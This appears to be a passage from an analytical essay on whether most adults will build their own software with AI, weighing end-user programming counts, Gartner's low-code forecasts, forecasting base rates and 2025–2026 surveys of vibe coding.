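In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm made a famous prediction that the United States would have 55 million "performers" of end-user programming by 2005. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), in *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, found that the figure relied on undocumented judgments. They explain in *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* that Boehm had estimated how many people would use computers in business, whether or not they programmed.

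They made a new estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys of what people do with computers at work, and from its projections of employment in 2012. The result depends heavily on who counts as a programmer:

| Group in American workplaces, projected for 2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| People who use a computer | 90 million |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases | Over 55 million |
| People who describe themselves as programming | Over 13 million |
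| Professional programmers | Fewer than 3 million |

In 2001, 62.3 percent of people who used a computer at work used spreadsheets or databases, and 15.2 percent did programming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Type of computer activity at work, 2001*. Applied to 90 million people, those shares give about 56 million spreadsheet or database users and 13.7 million people who did programming, which helps explain the numbers above.

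Boehm's figure of 55 million coincidentally matches the one for a different group, whom Scaffidi and his colleagues called *potential* end-user programmers because many of them might only fill in cells or look up records. Later writers have not always kept the groups apart. *End User Software Engineering* cites the study carefully, for more than 55 million people who use spreadsheets and databases, "many writing formulas". *Spreadsheet Prevalence* cites it for 13 million end-user programmers, but that total includes professionals, so about 10 million would be nearer. The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as programming.

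The United States had roughly 240 million adults in 2012, more than thirty years after VisiCalc. Even if all 55 million wrote formulas, fewer than one adult in four was programming at work. The true share was somewhat higher because people also used spreadsheets at home, but most adults had probably never built anything with the most successful tool of this kind.

### One builder for many colleagues

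Those who did build spreadsheets rarely worked alone. Nardi and Miller had expected to study individuals, but the people they interviewed kept talking about how "we" built a spreadsheet. Betty, the chief financial officer of a company with eight employees, wrote her own basic spreadsheets and went to Buzz, a programmer, for graphs and difficult formulas. Ray, a finance manager, knew a good deal about Lotus but had a programmer make custom menus for his staff.

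Nardi and Miller found people between the complete amateurs and the professionals, whom they called local developers. A local developer is an accountant or engineer who likes computers, learns one program well and helps everybody nearby. Nardi developed the idea in her 1993 book *A Small Matter of Programming*, where she argued that designers can never anticipate everything users will need (quoted in Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on A Small Matter of Programming*, 2016). Somebody close to the work has to add what the designers left out, but not every user needs to do this.

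In *Gardeners and Gurus*, Gantt and Nardi (1992) looked for the same pattern among users of computer-aided design (CAD) software, which is used to draw machine parts, circuits and buildings. They interviewed 21 users and three managers at seven companies. Users could write macros, short programs that carry out a series of drawing commands. Two engineers designing a lamp needed to draw parabolas, but their software couldn't. The engineers knew the mathematics and their colleague Mark knew the macro language, so the three of them wrote a macro together.

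Only seven of the 21 users were ordinary end users, and four of those had never customized or programmed anything. One of the four had a manager who forbade it. The other three preferred not to and had a colleague who did it for them. Carol, a drafter, enjoyed checking every detail of a drawing, while her colleague James liked to see what he could get the computer to do.

Eight of the others were informal local developers. Six more were officially recognized for the role, and one large company called such people "gardeners" or "gurus" because it wanted them to grow productivity. Warren, a full-time guru, supported seven engineers, and Ben supported twelve people. James helped five people individually and oversaw the customizations for a group of 100. None of the users went to a professional programmer for help with their macros.

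We can't tell from a few dozen people found by word of mouth how many builders a typical office has. CAD users were also unusually good with computers. But the arrangement makes sense in any office, because a macro that took a week to write can serve everyone who draws the same parts. If one person in ten makes tools for the other nine, all ten can depend on homemade software while 90 percent have built none. That would fall far short of the trial threshold, but it could give some encouragement to Thomas Paul Mann, who expects much of the software on people's Macs to come from friends and colleagues.

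### Gartner's citizen developers

Low-code and no-code tools, which let people assemble software from forms, menus and blocks, revived Martin's promise in the web browser era. *Low-Code Programming Models* (2022) describes their intended users as "citizen developers", who chose a career other than programming but know more than programmers do about the work the software is for. Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, made numerical forecasts about this idea and attached dates to them. Taft (2009) reported one of the earliest in the trade publication eWeek. Seven of Gartner's forecasts have come due or will by the end of 2026.

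| Gartner's forecast | Made | Due | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen developers build at least 25% of new business applications | 2009 | 2014 | Unknown |
| Active citizen developers outnumber professionals four to one at large enterprises | Before 2023 | 2023 | Depends on the definition |
| Companies use low-code for most application development | 2019 | 2024 | Probably missed |
| People who are not technology professionals build 80% of technology products and services | June 2021 | 2024 | Missed, on any ordinary reading |
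| Half of new low-code clients are business buyers outside IT | February 2021 | End of 2025 | Unknown |
| 70% of organizations' new applications use low-code or no-code | By 2022 | 2025 | Unknown |
| People outside IT are at least 80% of low-code users | December 2022 | 2026 | Unknown |

Measured results are hard to find for any of them, so the last column rests on indirect evidence. ADTmag's *Application Development Research Predicts Low-Code Tooling Takeover* (2019) reported Gartner's forecast that low-code would account for most development. Mendix's *Execute Your Development Needs with a Magic Quadrant™ Low-Code Leader* quotes a later Gartner report, which found that only 10 percent of software organizations used low-code as their main internal platform in 2024. By then Gartner was predicting 60 percent for 2028. The earlier forecast probably missed, but this isn't certain, because a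 company might build many small apps on a platform that isn't its main one.

Gartner's (2021) 80 percent forecast covered all "technology products and services", which would include phones, operating systems and commercial apps. Technology professionals still build those, so the forecast could be true only if every office macro counted as a product.

Some of the other forecasts would be weak evidence that people can make software without programmers, even if they came true. Gartner's (2021) forecast about new clients concerns who buys the tools, and a marketing department can buy one and hire a professional to use it. The 70 percent forecast that TechChannel News reported covers any new application that uses low-code, including those that professionals make. Gartner's (2022) forecast for 2026 is about the people who use low-code tools, not applications or all employees, as the low-code vendor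 ToolJet points out. A tool with ten users, eight of them outside IT, would satisfy it.

Gartner's forecast that citizen developers would outnumber professional ones by four to one might have been true before Gartner made it. The forecast, as worded in Quickbase's *Gartner® Report*, covers "active citizen developers at large enterprises". Techzine's *Citizen developers to outnumber professionals coders by 4 to 1* defines a citizen developer as anyone outside IT who makes scripts, functions or whole applications. If a spreadsheet formula counts as a function, the workplace estimates for 2012 already allowed for up to 18 citizen developers per professional.

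Counting only people who make apps gives a very different answer. In Kissflow's *CIO Low-Code Strategy Pulse Report 2025* (2025), 42 percent of IT leaders said that business users were between 1 and 5 percent of their app builders. In those companies, professional builders outnumber business users who build apps by at least 19 to one. IT leaders may not know about every app that other departments make, but Kissflow sells low-code tools and had no reason to want a low number. Another page on its site, *What Gartner Says About the Rise of the Citizen Developer*, updated in March 2026, repeats the four-to-one forecast but gives its date as 2026, three years later than the original.

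Professional developers widely adopted low-code. Forrester's *The Low-Code Market Could Approach $50 Billion By 2028* reports that 87 percent of enterprise developers use it for at least some of their work. Gartner's review of the leading platforms, *Magic Quadrant for Enterprise Low-Code Application Platforms* (Matvitskyy and Jain, 2025), describes the market as "now firmly oriented toward serving the needs of professional developers" and marks down one vendor, Creatio, partly for concentrating on citizen developers. The review leaves out simpler products made for amateurs, which Gartner treats as a separate market. But in February 2021 Gartner expected that market to bring in only $580 million that year, about 4 percent of all spending on low-code. Tools for amateurs tend to be cheap, so their share of users was presumably larger than their share of spending.

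Forrester, a rival research firm, is more optimistic about citizen developers. In Forrester's Developer Survey, 2025, 89 percent of development executives said their firm had a citizen-developer strategy or was planning one, though this does not show that any apps were finished. Forrester (2026) goes further, stating that business users now build applications, workflows and AI agents directly. Gartner's *Appian Turns to Modernization as AI-Native Tools Threaten the Low-Code Market* (2026) describes low-code vendors as under growing pressure from vibe-coding platforms and coding agents. If customers leave low-code vendors for those tools, Gartner's forecasts for low-code could fail even as more amateurs start to build software.

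### What Airtable learned

Airtable sells a cross between a spreadsheet and a database that teams can use to build their own tools for tracking orders or planning events. David Peterson was its sixteenth employee and led growth and partnerships while it went from no customers to 200,000, according to The Org's *David Peterson*. Now a venture investor, he writes in Indie Hackers' *Will AI override the need for no code tools entirely?* that he learned a hard lesson at Airtable, which was that "most people don't want to build their own tools". He says Airtable could have been a little easier to use, but difficulty never held back its growth, and there were fewer builders than the company had thought.

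He suspects that AI will run into the same limit. A friend of his, a local developer for hire, runs a business that designs, builds and maintains Airtable systems for Fortune 500 companies. Airtable was meant to let customers do without a specialist, but these companies pay one to use it.

This is one former employee's recollection of one company. An outsider can't easily tell people who don't want to build software from people who would if it took five minutes, since both close the window and leave. Airtable users also had to think about tables and how records relate to one another, which a parent who wanted a sleep tracker might find dull enough to give up on. Peterson's explanation could be right about Airtable and still be wrong about a tool that needs only a one-sentence request.

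Peterson partly concedes this. He notes that smartphone cameras led to Instagram but did not produce millions of Hollywood filmmakers, and that someone in 2008 who predicted only the lack of new filmmakers would have missed what mattered. He expects a similar product to emerge for software, though he doesn't know what it will look like.

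## What past cases can tell us about this one

David Peterson compared homemade software with smartphone photography. Someone who remembers BASIC and COBOL would probably compare it with those instead and make a more pessimistic forecast. A prediction's reference class is the set of past cases forecasters compare it with, and the base rate is the share of those cases that came true.

### The outside view

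In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately when they would finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculums, how similar teams had done. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the others', realized that about 40 percent had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, but nobody used the textbook.

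The team based its first estimates on the details of its own project, an approach Kahneman calls the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo blame overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view and on people's tendency to see each problem as unique.

Kahneman thinks forecasters should start from the base rate and then adjust it for what they know about the case. To guess the height of a woman in New York, he would start from the average for women in the city, then go higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. He also calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke, so it proves nothing about the method.

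The method works best with many similar cases with measured results. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, has a database of them that planners have used for London's Crossrail. Forecasts of demand for rail projects are typically 51 percent too high, according to *The outside view*. Predictions that everyone will program are far fewer and less alike, and most have no date.

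### How old technology forecasts turned out

Long-range technology forecasts of every kind are a much larger reference class. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 128 of these and found that 47, or 37 percent, had succeeded. She was strict about timing, so a 20-year forecast counted as a success only if the event happened between 14 and 26 years after the forecast.

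Other studies found higher rates. Albright (2002) had eight experts grade 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and they judged about 45 percent accurate. They gave very high marks to the prediction of cheap worldwide communication and very low marks to the prediction of human hibernation. Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90 to 95 percent to come true. At the high end, *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for predictions made in the 1990s about 2020.

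Averaging these rates and applying the result to Jensen Huang or Amjad Masad would be a mistake, because the studies graded forecasts differently and a forecaster can get a high score by predicting only easy things. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why its author learned little from such studies, including the one by Mullins that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "wide access" to a central data storage facility, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions.

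The studies are more useful for comparing kinds of forecast. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans had been significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting the technology itself. The same pattern appears in the predictions of three science-fiction writers. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports how researchers graded predictions from their nonfiction that looked at least 30 years ahead. Subtracting the predictions about what technology would be able to do from the totals leaves those about its interaction with the economy or culture:

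| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about technology and the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse in the second column, though some of these numbers are small and the table leaves out predictions too ambiguous to grade. Mullins makes a related distinction between a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010, which came true, and a forecast that they would be commonplace, which did not.

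The access threshold depends mainly on what the technology can do. Regular use and replacement also depend on how people choose to spend their free time, so forecasts of them deserve more doubt. Wise found that expertise hardly improved forecasts. Andrej Karpathy knows far more about language models than most people, but he can't work out from that how many parents will want to make a sleep tracker.

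*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Thomas Paul Mann's three-year estimate was an expert's answer to an interview question.

### Six failures and a chance of one in eight

A narrower reference class contains only attempts to get ordinary people to program. Six examples are Kemeny's BASIC, Papert's Logo, Ershov's second literacy, van Rossum's Python for everybody, Martin's fourth-generation languages and Gartner's citizen developers. Suppose none of the six reached the regular-use threshold.

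The base rate is then zero out of six, but six cases are too few to rule out success in a seventh. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), which here gives (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 1/8.

The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely before anyone looks at the record. The probability of six failures in a row is (1 − p)^6. If p were one half, six straight failures would happen only once in 64 tries, but if p were one tenth, they would happen more than half the time. The record therefore makes high values of p much less plausible than low ones. The average of p over all its possible values, each weighted by (1 − p)^6, is (1/56) ÷ (1/7), or 1/8.

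The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on poor inputs. With no cases, the rule gives a chance of one half, which is too high for the claim that most adults will take up a given activity. The six cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them as failures. In 1970 secretaries typed most managers' letters. Anyone who predicted then that managers would type their own was right, but nobody now cites that prediction as a lesson about forecasting. Adding two such forgotten successes raises the estimate to 3/10.

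Some of the six also did not predict regular use by most people. Kemeny was recalling a hope that millions would program, and Gartner's forecasts were about companies. Judging them by that standard makes the record look worse than it is.

The cases aren't independent either. Van Rossum knew about Logo and wanted to go beyond it, and nearly all of the six attempts required people to give a computer exact instructions in an unfamiliar form. If that requirement caused every failure, the six are closer to a single case, and Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1/3 chance of success.

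The estimate also depends on the threshold. A generous judge might say that Ershov's compulsory course reached the trial threshold for the pupils who took it. One success in six cases gives an estimate of 1/4. For the access threshold, the same judge might count BASIC, Logo and Python, since most people with a computer and some patience could have learned to write a small program in any of them. Three successes in six cases give an estimate of 1/2.

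The same history therefore supports estimates from one in eight to one in two. I would not defend any of these numbers to the nearest ten percent, but the estimate for regular use is at least right to be low, because it is unusual for most people to take up something that only specialists used to do.

### Other crafts that became easy

Most people do sometimes take up a task once left to specialists, though this is unusual. Photography is the best example. In 1888 Kodak sold its first camera with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest." Phones later removed the cost of film and the need to remember to bring a camera. By 2012 most Americans with a mobile phone were taking pictures with it. Photography is far past the regular-use threshold, and for family pictures it has probably reached replacement too, since relatives take most of them.

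Phones made video almost as easy, but fewer people publish any. *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, found that 52 percent of American adults on TikTok had ever posted a video there. A third of American adults used TikTok, so about one in six of all adults had posted on it. The median poster had put up six public videos since opening the account, and the most active quarter of users had made 98 percent of the public videos. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen calculated in *UX Roundup* (2024) that the average user in that quarter posted 147 times as many videos as the average user outside it.

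Nielsen had long promoted the 90-9-1 rule of thumb for such sites. In a typical online community, 90 percent of users only read or watch, 9 percent contribute occasionally and 1 percent produce about 90 percent of the material. He traces the pattern to research by Will Hill at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. TikTok's users are clearly more active than that, though they still contribute very unequally.

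The BBC challenged the rule in 2012 with a study of people's behavior across the whole internet. The Next Web (2012) reported that the study found nearly a quarter of people in Britain were lurkers, far below the rule's 90 percent. But the journalist Bobbie Johnson, whom Netimperative quotes, replied that the rule had only described single communities. Both can be right, because someone who silently reads forty sites and posts on another counts as a lurker in forty communities but as a contributor across the internet as a whole. Any count of app makers that comes from a single product will likewise miss people who make apps with other products.

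More recent figures for Britain are lower than the BBC's. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, puts the share of adult social media users who actively posted, shared or commented at 49 percent in a survey from late 2025. The figure for 2024 was 61 percent, though Ofcom changed its methods in between and calls the trend only indicative. Posting did not get harder in that time, but some people told Ofcom they had become more careful about what they put online, and some had stopped posting altogether.

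These figures all measure sharing, so they are an imperfect guide to personal software. A parent can make a sleep tracker without showing it to anyone, just as people take many photographs they never post. The number of people who make videos for themselves must be higher than the number who post them on TikTok.

Desktop publishing is closer to software in this respect. In the mid-1980s the Macintosh, the laser printer and the layout program PageMaker let a small office produce a newsletter that had previously needed a typesetter. Anyone with a word processor can now make a decent flyer, and many people have. Few need one every week, and nearly everything people read is still written and designed by someone else. Desktop publishing reached access and perhaps trial, but fell well short of replacement.

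Stoves, refrigerators and prepared ingredients made cooking much less work. In American time-use surveys, more than half of adults prepare food or clean up after a meal on an average day, even though they could buy every meal ready-made. Electric machines and printed patterns also made sewing easier, and schools taught it to generations of girls, but most people in rich countries now buy almost all their clothes.

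Of these six crafts, photography and cooking clearly came into regular use. Laplace's rule then gives a 3/8 chance that the next one will too, three times the estimate from the programming cases. Posting online is a close call, at 49 percent in Ofcom's figures, and counting it as a third success raises the chance to 1/2. Like the first list, this one is not a random sample, because anyone who picks the comparisons already knows how they turned out.

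The reasons for the differences are more informative. A photograph is useful immediately and needs no upkeep, whereas the choir's web page from the 1990s was out of date after every concert. This explains a good deal, but not why home sewing declined, since a homemade shirt is also useful immediately and needs little upkeep. Sewing declined because shops started selling cheap clothes that were good enough.

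Nobody sells pictures of your daughter's birthday, so you have to take them yourself. Restaurants sell dinner, but they have to cook each meal, so it costs much more than eating at home, and people are hungry again the next day. On TikTok, other people's videos are free and usually more entertaining than your own.

Software is cheap to copy, so one good sleep tracker can serve a million households for little more than it costs to serve one. A restaurant can't do that, so most software is more like shirts and TikTok videos than like dinner. The exceptions are apps that depend on the particulars of one family or office, such as a rota for three siblings who share the care of their grandmother. Like the birthday photograph, such an app has too few customers for any company to make it.

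### Which obstacles AI removes

AI has removed, or nearly removed, three of the obstacles that stopped people in the earlier cases. The first is syntax, the exact form a programming language requires for instructions. A parent can ask for a sleep tracker without knowing any syntax. App builders also handle the set-up, such as installing tools, and coding agents do much of the debugging.

Four other obstacles may remain. The parent has to notice that an app could fix a nuisance. She has to specify what she wants, including whether a nap in the car counts and what should happen if both parents press the button. She then has to check the result, and although a night's sleep of minus twenty hours is obviously wrong, a daily total that leaves out one short nap looks normal. Later she has to maintain the app, for example when the baby drops a nap or a phone update breaks a button.

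Nielsen thought in January 2024 that specifying would be a serious problem because systems like ChatGPT required users to express themselves well in writing, "which is a challenge for half of the population in rich countries" (quoted by Willison). The objection has weakened since then, because people can speak to an AI and it can ask them about the nap in the car. Complaining about a draft is also easier than describing the whole app in advance.

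AI could also reduce the other three obstacles by suggesting apps, testing them more thoroughly and repairing them when they break. None of the four is a permanent limit on what AI can do. But if two parents disagree about the car, even a perfect builder can't decide on its own which of them is right.

### Is this time different?

People who say this time is different can accept everything Kahneman says about base rates. He adjusts his guess about the woman's height when he hears about her son, and no longer needing to learn syntax is a similarly strong reason to adjust. If all six earlier attempts failed because they required exact instructions, they are weak evidence about a tool that doesn't. Even BASIC took some learning, while an app builder can produce a working draft minutes after a one-sentence request. Many people who would never take a course might try that. Nielsen (2025), in *Does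 User-Driven Design Still Need User-Centered Design?*, expects vibe coding to let specialists in other fields design software independently.

The record of computer forecasts also helps their case. Albright found that about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication in *The Year 2000* were correct, while no other field reached 50 percent. He attributes this success to steady trends, already visible in 1967, toward more capable and cheaper technology. AI that writes code has also been improving quickly and steadily. This is good evidence that the tools will keep getting better, but weaker evidence about how many people will use them.

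Skeptics can reply that COBOL, fourth-generation languages and low-code tools each also removed what looked like the main obstacle, yet most people still didn't build software. Kahneman's textbook team could also have listed plenty of reasons to think its project was different.

Another argument against the forecast seems more serious to me because it gets stronger as AI improves. People stopped writing HTML once something easier gave them what they had wanted from it. Similarly, an AI that can build a sleep tracker can also track the naps itself, so the parent has no app to design or maintain. If agents do more of the work directly, as Masad expects, better AI will give people fewer reasons to build apps even as it makes apps easier to build.

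The argument that "this time is different" is convincing about access, because syntax and set-up did keep most people from programming. It is much less convincing about regular use, since about half of adults on TikTok have never posted a video, even though almost all of them can.

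## Surveys of how many people have built software with AI

All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics* is the survey that comes closest to testing the trial threshold, which is that most people have built an app. All About Cookies, a consumer website that reviews digital products, surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2026. It found that 57 percent had heard of vibe coding and 13 percent had tried it. Nine percent had used AI to build "apps, tools, or workflows", while 59 percent had an idea for an app, tool or website they wanted to build.

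Base44, which sells an app builder, sponsored the survey, and the article about the results recommends Base44 throughout. Such a company would like to show that many people want to build software but few have started, because those people are its potential customers. The 59 percent and 9 percent figures both support that conclusion.

The article also overstates its own survey results. It says "hundreds of millions" of Americans have ideas they have never acted on, but 59 percent of American adults is about 160 million, and some of them have presumably acted. It attributes the gap between ideas and apps to a lack of awareness, but 44 percent of the sample had heard of vibe coding and not tried it, more than three times the share who had tried it.

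### How far to trust the 9 percent

If 9 percent of a random sample of 1,000 people say yes, the true share is probably between about 7 and 11 percent. The margin of error from chance alone is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points.

But this wasn't a random sample. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people answer researchers' questions for money, and they are probably more at ease with computers than most people. In the survey, 83 percent used AI at least weekly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, based on a survey that Elon University ran that same month. SSRS, a polling firm that tracks AI use, also gives 65 percent for May in *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026). The Prolific sample therefore contained too many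 AI users, and probably too many builders.

It is also unclear whether the 9 percent is a share of all Americans or only of regular AI users. All About Cookies writes "9% of Americans", but calls this a 77-point drop from the 86 percent of regular AI users who use AI to get quick answers. The subtraction makes sense only if both figures describe the same group. If they do, and "regular" means weekly, the builders were 9 percent of the 83 percent who use AI weekly, or about 7.5 percent of the sample.

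Correcting for the surplus of AI users in the sample lowers the estimate further. This correction assumes that only weekly users have built anything, and that weekly users on Prolific are as likely to build as those elsewhere. If the 9 percent is a share of the whole sample, then 9/83 of weekly users have built something. With 65 percent of adults using AI weekly, that comes to 7 percent of all adults. If the 9 percent is a share of regular users only, the estimate is 9 percent of 65 percent, or just under 6 percent of all adults.

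Not all of these people had built an app, since a "workflow" could be a routine that has a chatbot summarize the morning's email. Respondents also seem to have understood "build" loosely. In the same survey, 23 percent had used AI to "build or start something with income potential", and 10 percent of all respondents had earned money from something they built with AI. More people had apparently earned money from what they built than had built an app, tool or workflow, which is possible if some of them sold AI-made pictures or used a chatbot to write the listings for an online shop.

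Careless answers distort estimates of rare activities more than estimates of common ones. If three people in every hundred click at random and half of those click yes, they add about 1.5 points to the total. This hardly affects a figure of 60 percent but would be a sixth of the 9 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes one precaution in *Polling on AI usage* (2026). Its poll includes a made-up service in the list of AI services, and the polling company Ipsos removes anyone who claims to have used it. All About Cookies mentions no such check and no weighting of the answers to match the population.

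### What larger and more careful surveys found

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February, using a sample designed to represent all U.S. adults. Forty-nine percent used AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. The report gives figures for nine uses, from searching for information (42 percent) to companionship (4 percent), but not for coding or building apps. However, 51 percent of adults did not use chatbots at all, so unless many of them were using app builders without thinking of them as chatbots, most Americans could not have built an app with AI by February 2026.

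Ipsos (2026) came closer to answering the question in March, when it surveyed 2,021 adults for Epoch AI. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses, so people can't volunteer as they can on Prolific. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 37 percent of those had at some time used one for "technical work (e.g., math, data analysis, programming)". That is between 18 and 19 percent of all adults, but it includes people who used AI only for math or data analysis. The share who had programmed with AI must be smaller, though the count leaves out people who hadn't used AI that week.

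The same survey suggests that most people used AI lightly at the time. A third of users had used it on only one day that week. Even on their busiest day, 62 percent of users had used it for one or two quick tasks. Only 9 percent of users, or fewer than one in twenty of all adults, had ever used an AI system that completes tasks autonomously, as coding agents do.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 American citizens, asked about coding as a separate task and found that 11 percent had used AI to "assist in coding". Each person saw a random 15 of the 23 tasks, so only about 700 were asked about coding, and the margin of error is around 3 points. YouGov does not sell an app builder, and it weighted its sample to match the population, although people choose to join its panel.

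That 11 percent would be about 30 million people, and professional programmers can account for only a small part of it. The projection for 2012 was fewer than 3 million professional programmers in American workplaces, and even twice as many would be about 2 percent of adults today. The rest presumably include students, analysts and hobbyists, and some may only have asked for help with a spreadsheet formula. YouGov's wording could also miss people who built software without seeing any code. A parent who described a sleep tracker to an AI, for example, might say that she had not done any coding.

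*The right tool for the right job* (2026), by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions, implies a much higher figure. In its survey, 69 percent of respondents did not use AI for help with coding or programming, which leaves up to 31 percent who did, nearly three times YouGov's share. But EMI asked which AI tool people *prefer* for each task. Someone who has never written a program could still choose ChatGPT from a list, which takes a little less thought than answering that the question doesn't apply.

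### AI use doubled while coding stood still

Most of this evidence is American. The best multi-country figures come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which had YouGov survey about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 4 percent had used AI for programming or coding in the past week. The question asked what people had tried to do, "even if it didn't work", so the 4 percent includes people whose attempts failed.

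The figure had also been 4 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share of people who used AI each week rose from 18 to 34 percent, so the share of weekly users who coded with it fell from about a fifth to about an eighth. Tens of millions of people in these countries took up AI, but hardly any of them seem to have started coding with it. Simon and colleagues suggest that the people who wanted AI for coding were already using it in 2024.

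That is what one would expect of programmers, who heard about the tools first and had the most use for them. It is weaker evidence about what untrained people will do with better tools. The fieldwork ended in July 2025, some months before Andrej Karpathy says coding agents began to work reliably. The survey could also have missed a small change, because the researchers treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless. A rise from 4 to 5 percent would fall below that threshold, but it would mean a quarter more people coding.

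The institute repeated the survey between August and September 2026 and added three countries (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*). Weekly use of AI had reached 51 percent in the original six. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that AI agents had not become mainstream. Across the nine countries, 67 percent of people had not used an agent in the past week, 14 percent had used one for a real task and 13 percent had tried one just to experiment. These figures include agents used for other tasks, such as comparing train fares, so the share of people building software with agents every week was probably well under 14 percent. Some users of app builders may not have realized that they were using an agent, but their number would have to be enormous to bring regular use anywhere near half.

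| Survey | When | What people reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, six countries | June–July 2025 | Tried to use AI for coding in the past week | 4% |
| Ipsos, US | March 2026 | Ever used AI for math, data analysis or programming | 18–19%, counting only past-week AI users |
| YouGov, US | April 2026 | Ever used AI to assist in coding | 11% |
| All About Cookies, US | May 2026 | Ever tried vibe coding | 13% |
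| All About Cookies, US | May 2026 | Ever used AI to build apps, tools or workflows | 9%, or 6–7% after correction |
| EMI Research Solutions | 2026 | Prefer some AI tool for coding help | Up to 31% |

If we leave out the last row, a reasonable estimate is that 5 to 10 percent of American adults had built something with AI by the spring of 2026, and that fewer had built an app. This estimate may already be out of date. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. If building had grown as fast, 12 to 24 percent of adults would have built something. The Reuters Institute's figures give reason to doubt that it did, because coding grew more slowly than AI use the last time AI use doubled. Even 24 percent would be less than half the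 trial threshold.

### Building at work

Surveys of employees mostly ask about uses of AI other than building software. About one worker in five delegates work to AI, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026), which draws on a July survey of 1,106 employed Americans. The delegated work could be writing a report, for example, so this figure doesn't measure how many workers have built software.

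Ipsos asked a more relevant question in March. Of employed people who had used AI that week, 15 percent said they had started doing new tasks at work that they would not have done without it, and 79 percent said they had not. Anyone who had built their first app for work should have answered yes, as should anyone who had begun to translate documents or make charts, so building apps cannot have been common among these workers.

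An older Census Bureau survey, from June 2025, asked whether anyone in the household had used AI instead of hiring a human. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 4.5 percent of adults, about 12 million people, said yes. That group would include people who had built an app to avoid paying a developer, along with people who had used AI in place of a lawyer or a logo designer. The question would miss most personal software, such as a sleep tracker for one baby, because people rarely hire a developer to make it.

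### Who the builders are

Some surveys question only people who already build software with AI, and report what share of them have no training in programming. A large share does not show that many ordinary people build software, because the total number of builders could still be small.

The share of builders who can't code doesn't show how common building is among people who can't code. Suppose 125 of a town's 1,000 adults can code, which is close to the American share, since another All About Cookies survey found that fewer than one person in eight codes fluently. If 90 of the adults have built software with AI and 30 of those builders can't code, then 30 of the 875 people who can't code have built something (3.4 percent), compared with 60 of the 125 who can (48 percent). If the town has only nine builders and three can't code, people who can't code still make up a third of builders, but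 only about one in 300 people who can't code has built anything.

The headline figure, the share of builders who are untrained, doesn't show what share of untrained people build software, which is what the forecast depends on. To calculate that, a researcher would also need to know how many builders there are, which a survey of builders alone can't provide. Similarly, a survey of only employees who have built tools with AI can establish what they made and whether the IT department knew, but not how many of their colleagues made nothing.

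The mix of builders can also change without anyone new taking part. If 30 of the town's 60 trained builders lost interest, the untrained share would rise from a third to a half. Such a survey does show that some people without training can build software, which is mild support for the access threshold.

### What a wish to build is worth

In the May survey, 80 percent of the people with an idea, or 47 percent of the whole sample, said they would pursue it if it didn't require coding knowledge. Adding the 9 percent who had already built something gives 56 percent, assuming the two groups don't overlap. Even on these figures, the most optimistic in the survey, builders would be a majority only if about seven in eight of the people who said they would pursue their idea went on to build it.

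That would be a remarkable rate of follow-through. Saying yes to such a question takes no effort, and the question removes one obstacle without mentioning the evening that the work would take. That obstacle had also largely gone by then. Some respondents may not have known this, since most of those who had heard of vibe coding said they weren't completely familiar with what it could do. They might build something once they find out. Others will find that they liked having the idea more than they would like building it, for reasons that surveys of intentions are poor at uncovering.

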